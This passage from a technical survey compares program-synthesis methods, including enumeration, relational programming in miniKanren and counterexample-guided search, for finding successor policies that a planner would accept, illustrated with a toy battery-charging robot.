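The start-state test accepts 208 of the 714 programs and the every-state test accepts 178. The smallest optimal program is "if b<1 then C else W", and no other program of its size is optimal.

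### Complete lists and samples

Enumeration classifies every program up to the size it reaches, including the ones that fail. It therefore shows that no program of size 1 passes either test, which sampling could do only if it covered every program of that size.

Sampling can also misrepresent the boundary. If someone draws 50 of the 714 programs at random, with replacement, the chance that none behaves as WCW is (684/714)⁵⁰, or about 12%. WCW is the only behaviour on which the two tests disagree, so a person who missed it would conclude that the tests accept the same programs.

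The same caution applies to checking a single program on sampled inputs. In some recent work on game playing, a language model writes a program that simulates a game, and a planner uses the simulator to choose moves. One way to approve the simulator is to check that it accurately predicts randomly generated games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that passing this check does not guarantee the simulator is good enough to play with.

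Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, ran a complete search on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum upright. Their policies were decision trees, which are nested if-statements that each compare one measurement with a threshold, much like the robot's programs. The search tries smaller trees first, so it returns the smallest tree that achieves the best performance. If no tree within the size limit works, the search proves that none exists. Both guarantees hold only for the thresholds and starting states the user chose.

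Their search saves time by examining how each tree behaves when it runs. Suppose a tree tests whether a measurement is at least 1, and the lowest value that passes this test during the run is 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change any decision, so the search skips to 3. This cut the number of depth-two trees it had to run from 2.2 million to 49,000 for the cart, from 518,000 to 20,000 for the car, and from 845,000 to 126,000 for the pendulum.

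This shortcut works for the start-state test but not the every-state test. A search that compares only runs that start with a full battery would treat CCW and WCW as the same policy, but the every-state test accepts only CCW.

Discarding duplicates can remove boundary pairs. If an edit means changing one symbol, the robot's bank of eight programs contains no boundary pairs. The accepted program "if b<1 then C else W" is one edit away from the rejected "if b<1 then W else W", but the search discarded the second because it behaves like W. To find such pairs, the search has to regenerate the neighbours of each accepted program and look up their verdicts by behaviour, without further work from the planner. Among the eight programs of size 3, 12 pairs differ by one symbol, and four of these cross the boundary. In all four, the edit changes one of the two actions in an accepted program, while changing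 the threshold in an accepted program of this size never causes a rejection.

### When it is unsafe to discard duplicates

According to Kudasov, the search always keeps the first program with a given behaviour and discards only later duplicates. A planner that considers only behaviour therefore loses nothing, but one that also considers the source text may lose acceptable programs.

For example, suppose that the planner deducts 0.005 from the robot's reward for every comparison its program makes. Two programs of size 5 have the behaviour WCW:

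```
A: if b<1 then W else (if b<2 then C else W)
B: if b<2 then (if b<1 then W else C) else W
```

From a full battery, WCW makes the robot alternate between levels 2 and 1. Program A makes two comparisons at every step, for a total discounted penalty of 0.1. Program B makes only one comparison when the battery is full, for a total of 0.0737. Adding these to WCW's own shortfall of 0.4737 gives 0.5737 for A and 0.5474 for B. The start-state test with a tolerance of 0.55 rejects A and accepts B. If the search kept A and discarded B, it would wrongly report that no program with this behaviour passes.

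When programs can choose their own successors, the search has to compare them both on what they do and on which successors they would accept. Suppose two programs both act as CWW, but one would accept only a copy of itself and the other would accept WWW. They behave identically while in control, but only the first is hereditarily endorsed. If the search treats them as duplicates, discarding the second hides a dangerous program and discarding the first loses a good one. In a space of 714 programs, finding out what every program accepts takes 714 × 714 verdicts, or about half a million.

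Bottom-up search also requires that equivalent programs be interchangeable as parts of larger ones. Mathematicians call an equivalence with this property a congruence. Behaving the same at all three battery levels is a congruence, but producing the same run from a full battery is not. For example, the programs C and "if b<2 then W else C" both leave a fully charged robot at the charger forever. But in the gap of "if b<2 then … else W", C produces CCW, while the other program produces WWW and breaks the robot.

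Approximate comparisons can fail in the same way. *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2025) describes an earlier system, SyMetric, that groups programs whose outputs lie within a set distance of each other. This equivalence is not a congruence, so SyMetric uses rewrite rules to repair programs that come out nearly right. A planner that merged programs of similar value would face the same problem, because swapping one part for another of nearly equal value can greatly change the value of the whole program.

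Even an exact comparison can go wrong if the search doesn't distinguish whole programs from parts. In Kudasov's example, the search records every behaviour it has seen in a single table. Once it has tried x as a complete program, that behaviour is marked as used, so the search can't use x as part of a larger expression and never reaches x × x. Kudasov instead builds one bank and reuses its full contents wherever a part is needed. On six of eight harder arithmetic problems, this was 9 to 99 times faster than a search with a depth limit and a separate table for each call. It did worse on the other two because the order in which it generated expressions missed some compact ones.

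### Filling in partial programs

Top-down enumeration starts from the symbol P, so it spends much of its time on partial programs. Its main advantage is that rejecting a partial program also rejects every program that could be built from it.

Whatever fills the gap P in the partial program "if b<2 then P else C", the robot charges when its battery is full, so from the start it never earns anything. The planner can therefore reject all 74 completions of up to size 7 at once. In general, it finds an upper bound on the value of every completion by assuming that the gap is filled with the best possible action in every state, even if no program in the grammar could do so. If this bound falls short of V\* by more than the tolerance, the planner can drop the partial program.

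Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, use a bound of this kind to find the best decision tree up to a given depth. Their method starts with a whole family of trees and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the best policy available to the family, ignoring the requirement that it fit in a tree.
2. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, drop the family.
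3. Otherwise, ask a logic solver whether some tree in the family implements the policy. If one does, save it as the new best tree and drop the rest of the family.
4. If none does, split the family in two and go back to the first step with each half.

One of their examples is a robot in a slippery maze, where each move has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring cell. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average but needs a tree of depth four. The best tree of depth two takes 13.3 steps. A planner that tolerates one extra step on average would therefore accept the much simpler depth-two tree as its successor.

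They also found that compressing a known optimal policy can miss the simplest optimal program. In some of their problems, the optimal policy that a standard tool computed did not fit in a tree of depth five, although another optimal policy fitted in a tree of depth two. In a network model with 1.5 million states, they reduced a tree from 236 decision points to 22 by searching for smaller replacements for parts of it, and lost less than 1% of the performance. Their search is complete in theory, but most runs in their main comparison reached the 20-minute limit before covering every tree, so those runs provided good trees without proving that no better ones exist.

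Top-down search can also use reward to decide which gaps to fill first. In the method of Cui and colleagues, an upper level chooses a skeleton of loops with empty bodies, and a lower level fills in the bodies. The lower level runs partial programs and first expands those that earn the most reward, with a penalty for complicated structure. The best reward it finds then guides the choice of the next skeleton. This helps when a task gives reward for completing intermediate stages. But a partial program that earns nothing could still be the beginning of an acceptable one, so low reward alone does not justify discarding it.

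A search can combine the two directions. *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) describes a search that builds small parts bottom-up and inserts them into the gaps of partly written programs. The search generates candidates as it needs them instead of listing them all first, but in practice it still needed further pruning.

### Stating the test as a formula

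Given a grammar G and a formula φ, syntax-guided synthesis asks whether

```
there is a program f in G such that φ(f, x) holds for every input x
```

The grammar determines which programs can satisfy a formula. *Syntax-guided synthesis of agents for OpenAI Gym* (Fu, 2023) illustrates this with absolute value. The formula requires f(x) to be either x or −x, and not negative. If the grammar allows comparisons and if-then-else, one answer is "if x<0 then −x else x". If it allows only squares and square roots, the answer is the square root of x².

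For the planner, the inputs are states and the formula is the every-state test, V\*(s) − Vᵖ(s) ≤ ε. A solver normally returns a single program. To list the whole accepted set, the planner can add a condition that excludes the behaviour of the program just returned and run the solver again, repeating this until no program is left. For the robot, this takes three runs. The first two return CWW and CCW, and the third establishes that there are no others.

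Fu used a solver called cvc5 to try the approach on several small environments from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test problems for agents. In Cliff Walking, an agent must cross a grid of 4 by 12 squares without stepping off a cliff. Fu asked for a program that reached the goal within one step, then two, and so on, until the solver found one. Because the solver had ruled out every smaller number of steps, the program was sure to take a shortest path. After Fu turned off a slow simplification step, the solver took two to five minutes. A harder problem, in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination, was still unsolved after two hours in one of its worst cases. Fu then split the journey into two synthesis problems.

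Chance is a more basic problem. In the slippery version of Frozen Lake, another of Fu's environments, the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. No program can guarantee reaching the goal within any fixed number of steps, so a formula that requires this has no solution. Standard solvers for syntax-guided synthesis do not handle probabilities, so a planner there needs a checker that calculates values directly, like the one in Andriushchenko and colleagues' method.

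### Searching by cost and running time

A designer who expects some constructs to be more useful than others can give each grammar rule a weight and generate programs in increasing order of total weight instead of size. The weights often come from probabilities. A rule with probability q has weight −log₂ q, so the programs with the lowest total weight are the most probable. If each of the four rules in the robot's grammar has probability 1/4, every symbol adds 2 bits, and the programs appear in the same order as they would by size.

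A cost-guided search remains complete if there are finitely many rules and each has a positive cost, because only finitely many programs have a cost below any given amount. However, it rules out programs by cost rather than size. If the search reaches a cost of 20 without success, no program with a lower cost passes, but a small program made of high-cost rules still might.

Neither order takes account of how long a program runs. The robot's programs always finish after a few comparisons, but a grammar with loops contains programs that never finish, and a search that waits for one of them will be stuck. Levin search, which Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, avoids this by sharing time among all the programs. Let l(p) be the length of program p in bits, using a code in which no program is the beginning of another. In phase k, the search runs each program of length at most k for

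```
2^(k − l(p)) steps
```

and then moves on. Shorter programs get more time, and every program gets twice as much in each new phase.

In such a code, the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs is at most 1, so phase k takes at most 2^k steps. Suppose a program p passes the test and takes t steps to run and check. The search accepts p in the first phase that allows it t steps, unless another program has passed first. All phases up to and including that one take fewer than 4 · 2^(l(p)) · t steps in total. At 2 bits per symbol, "if b<1 then C else W" is 6 bits long, so the search finds it in less than 256 times the time needed to run and check it alone.

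Levin search may find a longer program before a shorter one if the longer one runs faster. A 24-bit program that takes 10 steps comes before a 20-bit program that takes 1,000, because 2²⁴ × 10 is less than 2²⁰ × 1,000. This makes Levin search a reasonable way to find one good successor. It is less useful for mapping the accepted set, because a program that has run out of time in every phase so far could still finish and pass in a later one.

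### From random programs to language models

Much of the early work on synthesizing whole policies as programs used Karel, a small language for a robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues used the term "program aliasing" for different programs with the same behaviour, such as "repeat twice: move" and "move, move". They kept the duplicates and used programs from a randomly generated set of 50,000 to train a neural network to place programs with similar behaviour close together. They then searched the resulting space for programs that earned high rewards.

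*Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) showed that a simpler method, hill climbing on the program text, could significantly outperform searches in learned spaces. Hill climbing generates random variants of the current program, moves to one with a higher reward, and stops when none has one. Each variant replaces one part of the program, so a record of the search would contain many pairs of similar programs with different rewards. A planner looking for boundary pairs could start from these, though hill climbing normally discards them.

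In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write the starting programs for hill climbing. GPT-4 often made mistakes in Karel's unfamiliar syntax, so the researchers asked it to write in a restricted form of Python and converted the result. The search started with 32 variants at a time and gradually increased to 2,048. One of the hardest tasks, DoorKey, requires the robot to find a key in one room and take it to a target in another. Earlier methods had not solved it reliably after testing a million programs, but the new method did so after about 500,000. GPT-4's first attempts had the right two-stage structure, and hill climbing corrected the navigation. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to revise its own programs without hill climbing, the programs stopped improving after about two rounds.

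By 2026, language models could write complete policies for many small games. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write and repeatedly revise Python programs for 16 one-player text games. Their search kept a tree of program versions and chose which to revise next by balancing high-scoring versions against less-explored ones. A program scored zero if it made an illegal move, and otherwise between 0.5 and 1 depending on its reward. After an average of 89 revisions per game, the final programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting and 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which chose their moves directly. GPT-5.2 did better in five games, the programs did better in three, and they tied in eight. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640. A planner whose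 reward falls as it computes more would gain by handing control to such a program.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a similar loop for groups of agents that all run the same program. A language model writes a policy, and the system checks its syntax and runs it briefly before the full evaluation. A search for successors could use the same order, leaving the planner's test for last because it takes more computation.

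A language model's proposals are not a representative sample of the program space. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) ran 52 separate searches for programs to control hot steel rolling, nearly all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each program decides how much to thin the steel on each pass, how long to wait between passes and how fast to roll. The best program scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple one written by hand, but only one of the 52 searches found it. The model tended to return to conventional steelmaking designs. A list of its proposals would therefore leave large parts of the boundary unexplored, and if some kind of program were missing from the list, that would not show that the planner rejects it.

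Siboni and colleagues also had to decide how long each search should run before restarting. Like Levin search, their method does not require knowing the right running time in advance. It repeats short runs and occasionally allows longer ones, with lengths in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. In simulations based on their earlier searches, this schedule took 1.1 to 1.8 times as many attempts as the best fixed length, which they could identify only afterwards.

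They then audited all 174 programs from the searches and proved key safety properties for each. Yet the highest-scoring program stalled under some operating conditions outside the range used in the search. This went undetected because the reward covered only eight scenarios and none of the safety properties required the program to keep making progress. The start-state test has the same weakness when it accepts WCW.

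A planner could first test programs generated by a language model, then enumerate the rest of the program space in order of size. For the robot, the model would probably generate "if b<1 then C else W" immediately. It would be much less likely to generate WCW, which has no obvious purpose, but enumeration would still reach it at size 5.

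## Running the planner backwards with relational programming

Enumeration and top-down search both propose a program and then test it. Relational programming can run the test in reverse. The user supplies the verdict, and the search finds programs that would receive it. This works because a relation has no fixed inputs and outputs. A function that joins lists takes two lists and returns a third. The corresponding relation holds among three lists when joining the first two gives the third, and any of the three can be unknown.

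In *A Unified Approach to Solving Seven Programming Problems (Functional Pearl)*, Byrd, Ballantyne and colleagues (2017) start with a relation that appends two lists, written in miniKanren, a family of small relational languages. Given (a b c) and (d e), it returns (a b c d e). Given the result and the second list, it returns (a b c), and given only the result, it returns all six ways of splitting it into two lists. They also wrote a relational interpreter, which relates a program to its value. Given only a value, the interpreter synthesizes programs that produce it. They used it to generate 99,000 programs whose value is the list (I love you).

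### One query, step by step

A relational interpreter for the battery robot's programs takes only a few lines. The relation below holds if program p takes action a at battery level b:

```
acts(p, b, a) holds if one of these does:
  1.  p = W  and  a = W
  2.  p = C  and  a = C
  3.  p = (if b<1 then q else r)  and
        either b = 0 and acts(q, b, a), or b ≠ 0 and acts(r, b, a)
  4.  p = (if b<2 then q else r)  and
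        either b ≠ 2 and acts(q, b, a), or b = 2 and acts(r, b, a)
```

The equals sign here stands for unification, which makes two expressions identical by filling in unknowns, or fails if that is impossible. *Multi-stage Relational Programming* (Ballantyne, Sanna and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which unifying the pair (dog, p) with the pair (p, q) forces both p and q to be dog. In the robot's relation, q and r are fresh variables, unknowns that the search introduces when it needs them.

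Suppose the user wants a program with the behaviour CWW. The query is to find a p for which acts(p, 0, C), acts(p, 1, W) and acts(p, 2, W) all hold. The search begins with the first of these requirements and tries the four alternatives:

1. It sets p to W. The action would then have to be both C and W, so unification fails.
2. It sets p to C. This meets the first requirement but fails the second, because C charges at level 1.
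3. It sets p to "if b<1 then q else r", with q and r unknown. At level 0 the program runs q, so q must charge there, and the simplest choice is C. At level 1 the program runs r, so r must work there, and the simplest choice is W. This also meets the third requirement, so the search returns "if b<1 then C else W".
4. It sets p to "if b<2 then q else r". The same branch q must now charge at level 0 and work at level 1, so q has to contain another if, and the answers are larger.

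In the third alternative, the search settles each branch from the action it has to produce, without building and testing every combination of branches.

The third and fourth alternatives lead back to the relation itself, so the tree of possibilities is infinite. A depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end before trying the next, could keep nesting ifs inside ifs forever. miniKanren interleaves the branches, working on one for a while and then moving to another, so it eventually reaches every answer. Byrd and colleagues' version also gives more time to branches that have already produced intermediate results.

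A search that reaches every answer may not stop after finding the last one. In *miniKanren, Live and Untagged*, Byrd, Holk and Friedman give a query with three answers scattered among branches that loop forever. The search returns all three if the user requests three answers, but never finishes if the user requests four.

### The boundary-pair query

With the planner as a relation too, a search for boundary pairs is a query with three requirements:

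```
find p and q such that
    edit(p, q)
    planner(p, accept)
    planner(q, reject)
```

The query searches for two programs that differ in one subterm (any part of a program, such as an action or a condition), where the planner returns "accept" on the first and "reject" on the second. For the robot, edit(p, q) can hold in three cases: p and q are the two different actions, they have the same branches but different conditions, or they differ only inside one branch, where the two versions are one edit apart.

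The second unknown, q, adds little to the search because it has to be a neighbour of p. Each symbol in the robot's grammar has exactly one alternative, so a program of size 7 has only seven neighbours. The 640 programs of that size form 204,480 pairs, of which 2,240 are one edit apart.

The robot's every-state rule, to charge at level 0 and work at level 2, gives a very short planner:

```
planner(p, accept) holds if acts(p, 2, W) and acts(p, 0, C)
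planner(p, reject) holds if acts(p, 2, C) or acts(p, 0, W)
```

Among programs of size 3, the query has the same four answers that enumeration found. But this planner is short only because someone already worked out where the boundary lies. To find the boundary on its own, a planner would have to compute values.

Byrd and colleagues solved a query of the same form. They wanted programs that evaluate to 42 under lexical scope and to 137 under dynamic scope. These are two rules for deciding what a variable refers to. Under lexical scope, a function looks up its variables where the programmer wrote the function, and under dynamic scope it looks them up where the program calls it. The researchers wrote one relational interpreter for each rule, with a small difference in how they apply functions, and ran both on the same unknown program. With names filled in, the first answer was:

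```
((lambda (x)
   (((lambda (x) (lambda (y) x)) 42) 0))
 137)
```

Here "lambda (x)" introduces a function of x. The innermost function returns x. It sits inside a function that sets x to 42, but the program calls it from a place where x is 137. Finding 100 such programs took 1.7 seconds on a 2013 laptop.

Their query has one unknown program and two interpreters that must give different results for it, whereas the boundary-pair query has two unknown programs and one planner that must distinguish them. An even closer match is the query for a program that the start-state test accepts and the every-state test rejects. It also has one unknown and two evaluators, and for the robot all its answers have the behaviour WCW.

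The scope query was fast when the dynamic scope requirement came first and very slow when the lexical scope requirement came first. In the slow order, the search quickly found many partial programs that gave 42 under lexical scope, but some of them never finished under dynamic scope. miniKanren spends half its effort on the first such candidate, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. If the early candidates never finish, the tenth gets less than a thousandth of the effort.

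### Programs that produce themselves

A quine is a program whose value is its own text. A relational interpreter can search for one with a very short query that uses the same unknown as both the program and its value. Byrd, Holk and Friedman found quines this way. In the 2017 version, the first three answers are trivial, because numbers and the constants true and false evaluate to themselves. The fourth is a real program that applies a function to the function's own text. The function takes a piece of text and returns it followed by a quoted copy.

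If a program's value is the text of the program that will run next, a quine is the simplest program that reproduces itself as its successor. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a query for a self-preserving agent would look for a program p that, at every battery level, returns some action paired with p itself. Adding planner(p, accept) would restrict the answers to programs that also behave well. A program that returns itself in this way exists for any computable policy, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene that lets a program use its own text in its calculations.

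Both papers also generate twines, which are pairs of different programs that each evaluate to the other. As successors, they would hand control back and forth forever. If neither would accept any other successor and both behave acceptably, then both are hereditarily endorsed, because the pair is closed under succession. Byrd and colleagues extended the query to thrines, which are cycles of three programs, but warn that this query may run out of memory unless the interpreter supports a smaller language.

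Self-reproduction is weaker than reflective consistency. A quine returns its own text without examining any alternative, so it doesn't test for endorsement. To search for a planner that would accept planners like itself, we would need a query in which the unknown program contains a planner and that planner is run on a description of itself. Such a program would be much larger than any quine in these papers.

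### Writing the planner as a relation

One way to turn an ordinary planner into a relation is to rewrite it by hand. Byrd, Holk and Friedman show how to do this for an interpreter by giving each function an extra argument for its result, replacing pattern matching with unification, and making sure that no two cases overlap, because earlier cases in a relation don't take priority over later ones. Another way is to convert the planner automatically. According to *An Empirical Study of Partial Deduction for miniKanren* (2021), this can turn a program that checks solutions into one that finds them, but the result is often inefficient because the conversion adds many extra unifications.

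The third way leaves the planner as it is and runs it inside a relational interpreter. Byrd and colleagues did this with a small proof checker, an ordinary function that returns true if a proof in propositional logic is valid. They fixed the result to true, asked for a proof of C from A, A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C, and left the steps unknown. The search filled in the steps, so the unchanged checker worked as a theorem prover. A planner also takes an input, a candidate successor, and returns a verdict, so the same method would find successors if the verdict were fixed to approval and the candidate left unknown.

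Arithmetic makes this harder for a planner than for a proof checker. miniKanren has no built-in arithmetic that runs in every direction. *Visualizing miniKanren Search with a Fine-Grained Small-Step Semantics* (2025) describes the usual substitute, a library that represents numbers as lists of binary digits. It does run backwards. When Byrd, Holk and Friedman searched for expressions with the value six, the seventh answer was 2 × 3. But the library handles whole numbers, while the robot's values are fractions. For CWW, the value at level 1 satisfies V = 1 + 0.81 · V. Writing V as n/d turns this into

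```
100 · n = 100 · d + 81 · n
```

with the solution 100/19. Every candidate produces equations like this, and while its actions are unknown, so are the numbers in the equations.

Maximization also adds choices. As a relation, the maximum of x and y has two cases: x is at least as large and is the maximum, or y is larger and is the maximum. If x and y are unknown, the search has to consider both. If the planner finds the best of two actions in each state, the search could have to consider as many as eight combinations for the robot, and more than a million for a world with 20 states. Computing V\* beforehand with an ordinary program avoids this, and is possible because the optimal values do not depend on the candidate. The query then contains V\* only as constants.

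A more basic difficulty is that running the test backwards saves work only if the test can reject a candidate before it is complete. *chrKanren* (Sanna, Byrd and Amin, 2026) discusses this for type checkers, which reject programs that combine the wrong kinds of data. If a query simply combines a relational type checker with a relational interpreter, the interpreter generates complete programs and the type checker rejects the ill-typed ones, which is ordinary generate-and-test. A planner that solves the value equations only after every action is fixed would have the same problem, and running it backwards would be a slow form of enumeration. To do better, the planner would need to apply bounds to partial programs, as the top-down methods do.

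### Rejections and endless searches

The boundary-pair query needs "reject" as an answer, but in miniKanren a failed search returns no answer. In Byrd, Holk and Friedman's translation of variable lookup, for example, the original function returns false when a name is missing, but the relation just fails. A planner translated this way would return "accept" for good programs and nothing for bad ones, so the boundary-pair query would have no answers.

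Crashes cause a similar problem. Byrd and colleagues wanted only programs that finish normally, so their interpreters treat an error as a failure. This shortcut speeds up a search for acceptable successors. But a successor that crashes should be rejected, and such an interpreter never reports the crash to the planner.

The planner therefore has to halt with one of two verdicts on every candidate. An exact planner for a finite world can do this, because its value equations always have a solution. A planner that accepts a program when it finds a proof may search forever if no proof exists. *CaVE* (2026) describes stableKanren, a variant of the language that adds a negation operator. This operator would let a user write "not accepted" directly, but establishing it would still require the search for an acceptance to end.

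A search can also run forever even when the planner always halts. For example, the partial program "if b<2 then P else C" has no acceptable completion. The short planner checks level 2 first, so a query for a completion fails immediately and returns an empty list. If the planner checked level 0 first, the search would keep finding programs P that charge at that level, reject each at level 2, and never stop. Neither order works for every query, because the search for a completion of "if b<2 then W else P" stops only if the planner checks level 0 first.

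When such a query does stop with an empty list, this proves that no completion, however large, satisfies it. Byrd and colleagues call this a refutation. They used one to show that an unfinished function for removing items from a list would fail the programmer's tests no matter how its three gaps were filled.

Sanna and colleagues obtain more refutations by adding constraint handling rules, which fire as soon as they have enough information, regardless of the order in which it arrives. In their example, q is an unknown expression that gives the first part of a pair. The second part is 2, and the pair has to equal (1, 3). Ordinary miniKanren runs forever because it keeps finding expressions for q that give 1. The rules split the requirement in two and compare 2 with 3 immediately, so the search ends without trying any value of q.

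A similar rule would help with the robot. Suppose acts is a constraint, and a rule makes the search fail if one program has to take two different actions at the same level. In one part of the boundary-pair query, p and q differ only in their outermost condition. Both run the same first branch at level 0 and the same second branch at level 2. Accepting p and rejecting q would require one of these branches to take two different actions at the same level, so the rule makes this part of the search fail. This proves that changing the outermost condition never moves a program across the every-state boundary. Enumeration could establish this only for programs up to the largest size it reached.

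### Compiling the known part of a query

In a boundary-pair query, the planner's text is known and only the successors are unknown. A relational interpreter still has to reinterpret the planner's text for every branch of the search, identifying each construct before acting on it. Ballantyne and colleagues remove this overhead with staging, or doing part of a computation in advance. Their multi-stage miniKanren translates the known text into miniKanren code before the search starts. For instance, it reduces the expression "false or x" to the single requirement that the result equals x. Where the text has a gap, the generated code calls the ordinary interpreter.

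They tested 23 queries on a 2021 laptop, running each benchmark once. Staging made 22 of them faster. The following table gives a selection, with times that exclude the staging itself, which never took more than 0.4 seconds:

| Task | Without staging | With staging | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a regular expression that matches a string (10 runs) | 77.0 s | 0.43 s | 179 |
| Complete the base case of a Fibonacci function (1,000 runs) | 46.4 s | 0.95 s | 49 |
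| Find a quine through a second interpreter | 25.6 s | 1.7 s | 15 |
| Prove C from A, A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C | 0.022 s | 0.001 s | 22 |
| Prove a longer chain of implications | over 5 min | 1.1 s | over 273 |
| Fill three gaps and two starting values in a Fibonacci function | over 5 min | 1.8 s | over 167 |
| Fill in the arguments of a recursive call in a miniKanren program | 23.2 s | 6.8 s | 3.4 |
| Complete part of a list-joining function (100 runs) | 0.20 s | 0.08 s | 2.4 |
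| Repeat list items an unknown number of times (1,000 runs) | 0.24 s | 0.29 s | 0.8 |

The last task ran more slowly because staging was meant to exploit an argument that was unknown. On four tasks, the staged interpreter was also 6 to 200 times faster than the hand-tuned one from 2017, but the comparison is rough because the two interpreters support different language features and run on different systems.

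The proof tasks are the best guide to how a planner might perform, since they also run a known checker on an unknown object. In their benchmark group, staging made the queries that could finish without it 6 to 179 times faster. But a proof checker mostly compares symbols, whereas a planner would also have to do the slow arithmetic. The benchmark that depends most on arithmetic, finding the number whose eighth power is 6,561, ran only 1.26 times faster with staging.

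The programs in these experiments are small. In the larger Fibonacci task, the three gaps were filled with two variable names and one addition. Byrd and colleagues' tuned interpreter could synthesize the whole body of the list-joining function from four examples, but not much larger complete recursive programs. Staging makes each step faster without reducing the number of branches. If each extra symbol in a successor made the search four times longer, a 50-fold speed-up would add fewer than three symbols to the largest program the search could find.

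Other work tries to reduce the number of branches or choose among them better. *Neural Guided Constraint Logic Programming for Program Synthesis* (2018) uses a neural network to guide miniKanren's choice of which partial programs to expand. Kudasov finds that the usual relational methods work on very small programs but quickly become too slow on realistic ones, so he added his bank of programs. His version does not yet support constraints such as "p is not equal to q", which the twine query needs. He also warns that discarding duplicates could lose answers when two partial programs behave alike but have different constraints.

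## Counterexample-guided search for successors

Running the planner backwards is hard if its test involves arithmetic. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) runs the planner forwards, as enumeration does. Unlike enumeration, it also has the planner report a situation in which each rejected program fails, and the search then skips every other program that fails there. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, traces the key ideas to a 2006 paper he wrote with four colleagues, and the name to a 2008 paper.

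### Propose, check, add an example

With the every-state test, the search is for a program that satisfies the planner in every state. The "every" is the hard part when there are many states. CEGIS replaces it with a short list of states, and lengthens the list only when a program fits the list but fails somewhere else:

```
E := an empty list of states
repeat:
    1. find a program p that passes the test in every state in E
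       (if there is none, stop: no program in the space is acceptable)
    2. look for a state s in which p fails the test
       (if there is none, stop and return p)
    3. add s to E
```

A synthesizer carries out the first step and a verifier carries out the second. Here the verifier is the planner.

For the battery robot, suppose that the tolerance is 0.55 and the synthesizer tries smaller programs first:

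1. The list is empty, so any program fits, and the synthesizer proposes W. The planner rejects it and reports b = 0, where W breaks the robot and falls 4.737 short.
2. The next program, C, also earns nothing from b = 0, so the synthesizer skips it. The first program that fits is "if b<1 then C else W".
3. The planner finds no state in which this program fails, so the search returns it.

Of the 714 programs up to size 7, 506 fail at b = 0, so the first counterexample removes more than two thirds of the space.

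To list the whole accepted set, the search again excludes each behaviour it has returned and continues. The next program to fit has the behaviour CCW, and the planner accepts it. The one after that has the behaviour CWC, which does well from an empty battery because it alternates between charging and working, but the planner rejects it at b = 2, where it charges forever. No other behaviour passes at both b = 0 and b = 2, so the search is complete after sending four programs to the planner instead of eight.

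The first step can take more work here than in most synthesis problems, where checking a program on one input means running it once. The value of a state depends on every state the program goes on to reach, so checking a successor in one state can take almost as much work as checking it in all of them. The planner can help by reporting which of the program's choices caused a failure.

### When the loop must end

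Every counterexample rules out at least the program that failed. It is also a new state, because that program had already passed in every state on the list. The loop therefore ends if there are finitely many programs or states, as long as the synthesizer can always find a program that fits or establish that there is none. The robot has three battery levels, so at most three programs can fail before the search finds a successor, however large the grammar is.

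If both are infinite, the loop may run forever. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives an example with one unknown whole number, written in binary. Its digits, counted from the right starting at position 0, must be 0 in even positions and 1 in odd ones. The number 10, or 1010 in binary, is correct through position 4 but fails at position 5. A larger number can correct position 5 but fails at a later position. The loop never ends because every finite list of positions has a number that fits it, but no number fits all positions.

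Even a finite search could take far too long. Solar-Lezama's system fills the gaps in partial programs, some of which have more than 2³⁰⁰ completions and up to 2¹²⁸ inputs. It relies on the hypothesis that a few well-chosen inputs are usually enough to exclude every wrong completion, and his experiments on 30 problems support this. Most problems needed a modest number of rounds, and the count rose by about one for every 15 doublings of the candidate space. For the AES encryption cipher, the system found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying only 600 candidates.

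One exception was the problem of filling in a lookup table for adding two 4-bit numbers. It took as many rounds as there were inputs, because each input gives information about only one entry. A successor that is a table with a separate action for every state could be similarly slow to find.

CEGIS does worst when each wrong program fails in only a few situations. Solar-Lezama's lecture gives the example of finding a constant c such that x never equals y + c. There is no such constant, but each pair of numbers rules out only one value of c. Successors can have the same kind of flaw. Suppose all the candidates follow CWW, except that each works at one clock reading, k, regardless of the battery level. The every-state test rejects every candidate, because each one breaks the robot if the battery is empty at time k. But one counterexample rules out at most 11 values of k, because the battery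 is empty only every second step and discounting hides a breakdown more than 20 steps away. If k can be any number up to a million, the search needs over 90,000 counterexamples to rule out every candidate.

### What different counterexamples can teach

A planner may be able to choose which counterexample to report. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, studied how this choice affects what a search can learn when there are infinitely many possible programs. In their model, a program corresponds to a set of whole numbers, each representing a possible behaviour. Larger numbers can represent longer runs. The learner receives a stream of examples from the target set that eventually includes every member. It also proposes sets, and the verifier can respond with a counterexample, which is a member of the proposed set that is not in the target set. The learner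 succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the target set.

Jha and Seshia first compared arbitrary counterexamples with the smallest ones, which engineers often prefer because short failures are easier to understand. Both kinds let the learner identify the same classes of programs. A learner that receives a large counterexample can find the smallest one by proposing sets with a single member, starting from the smallest possible member. Small counterexamples might still make the search faster, but they did not study speed for infinite classes.

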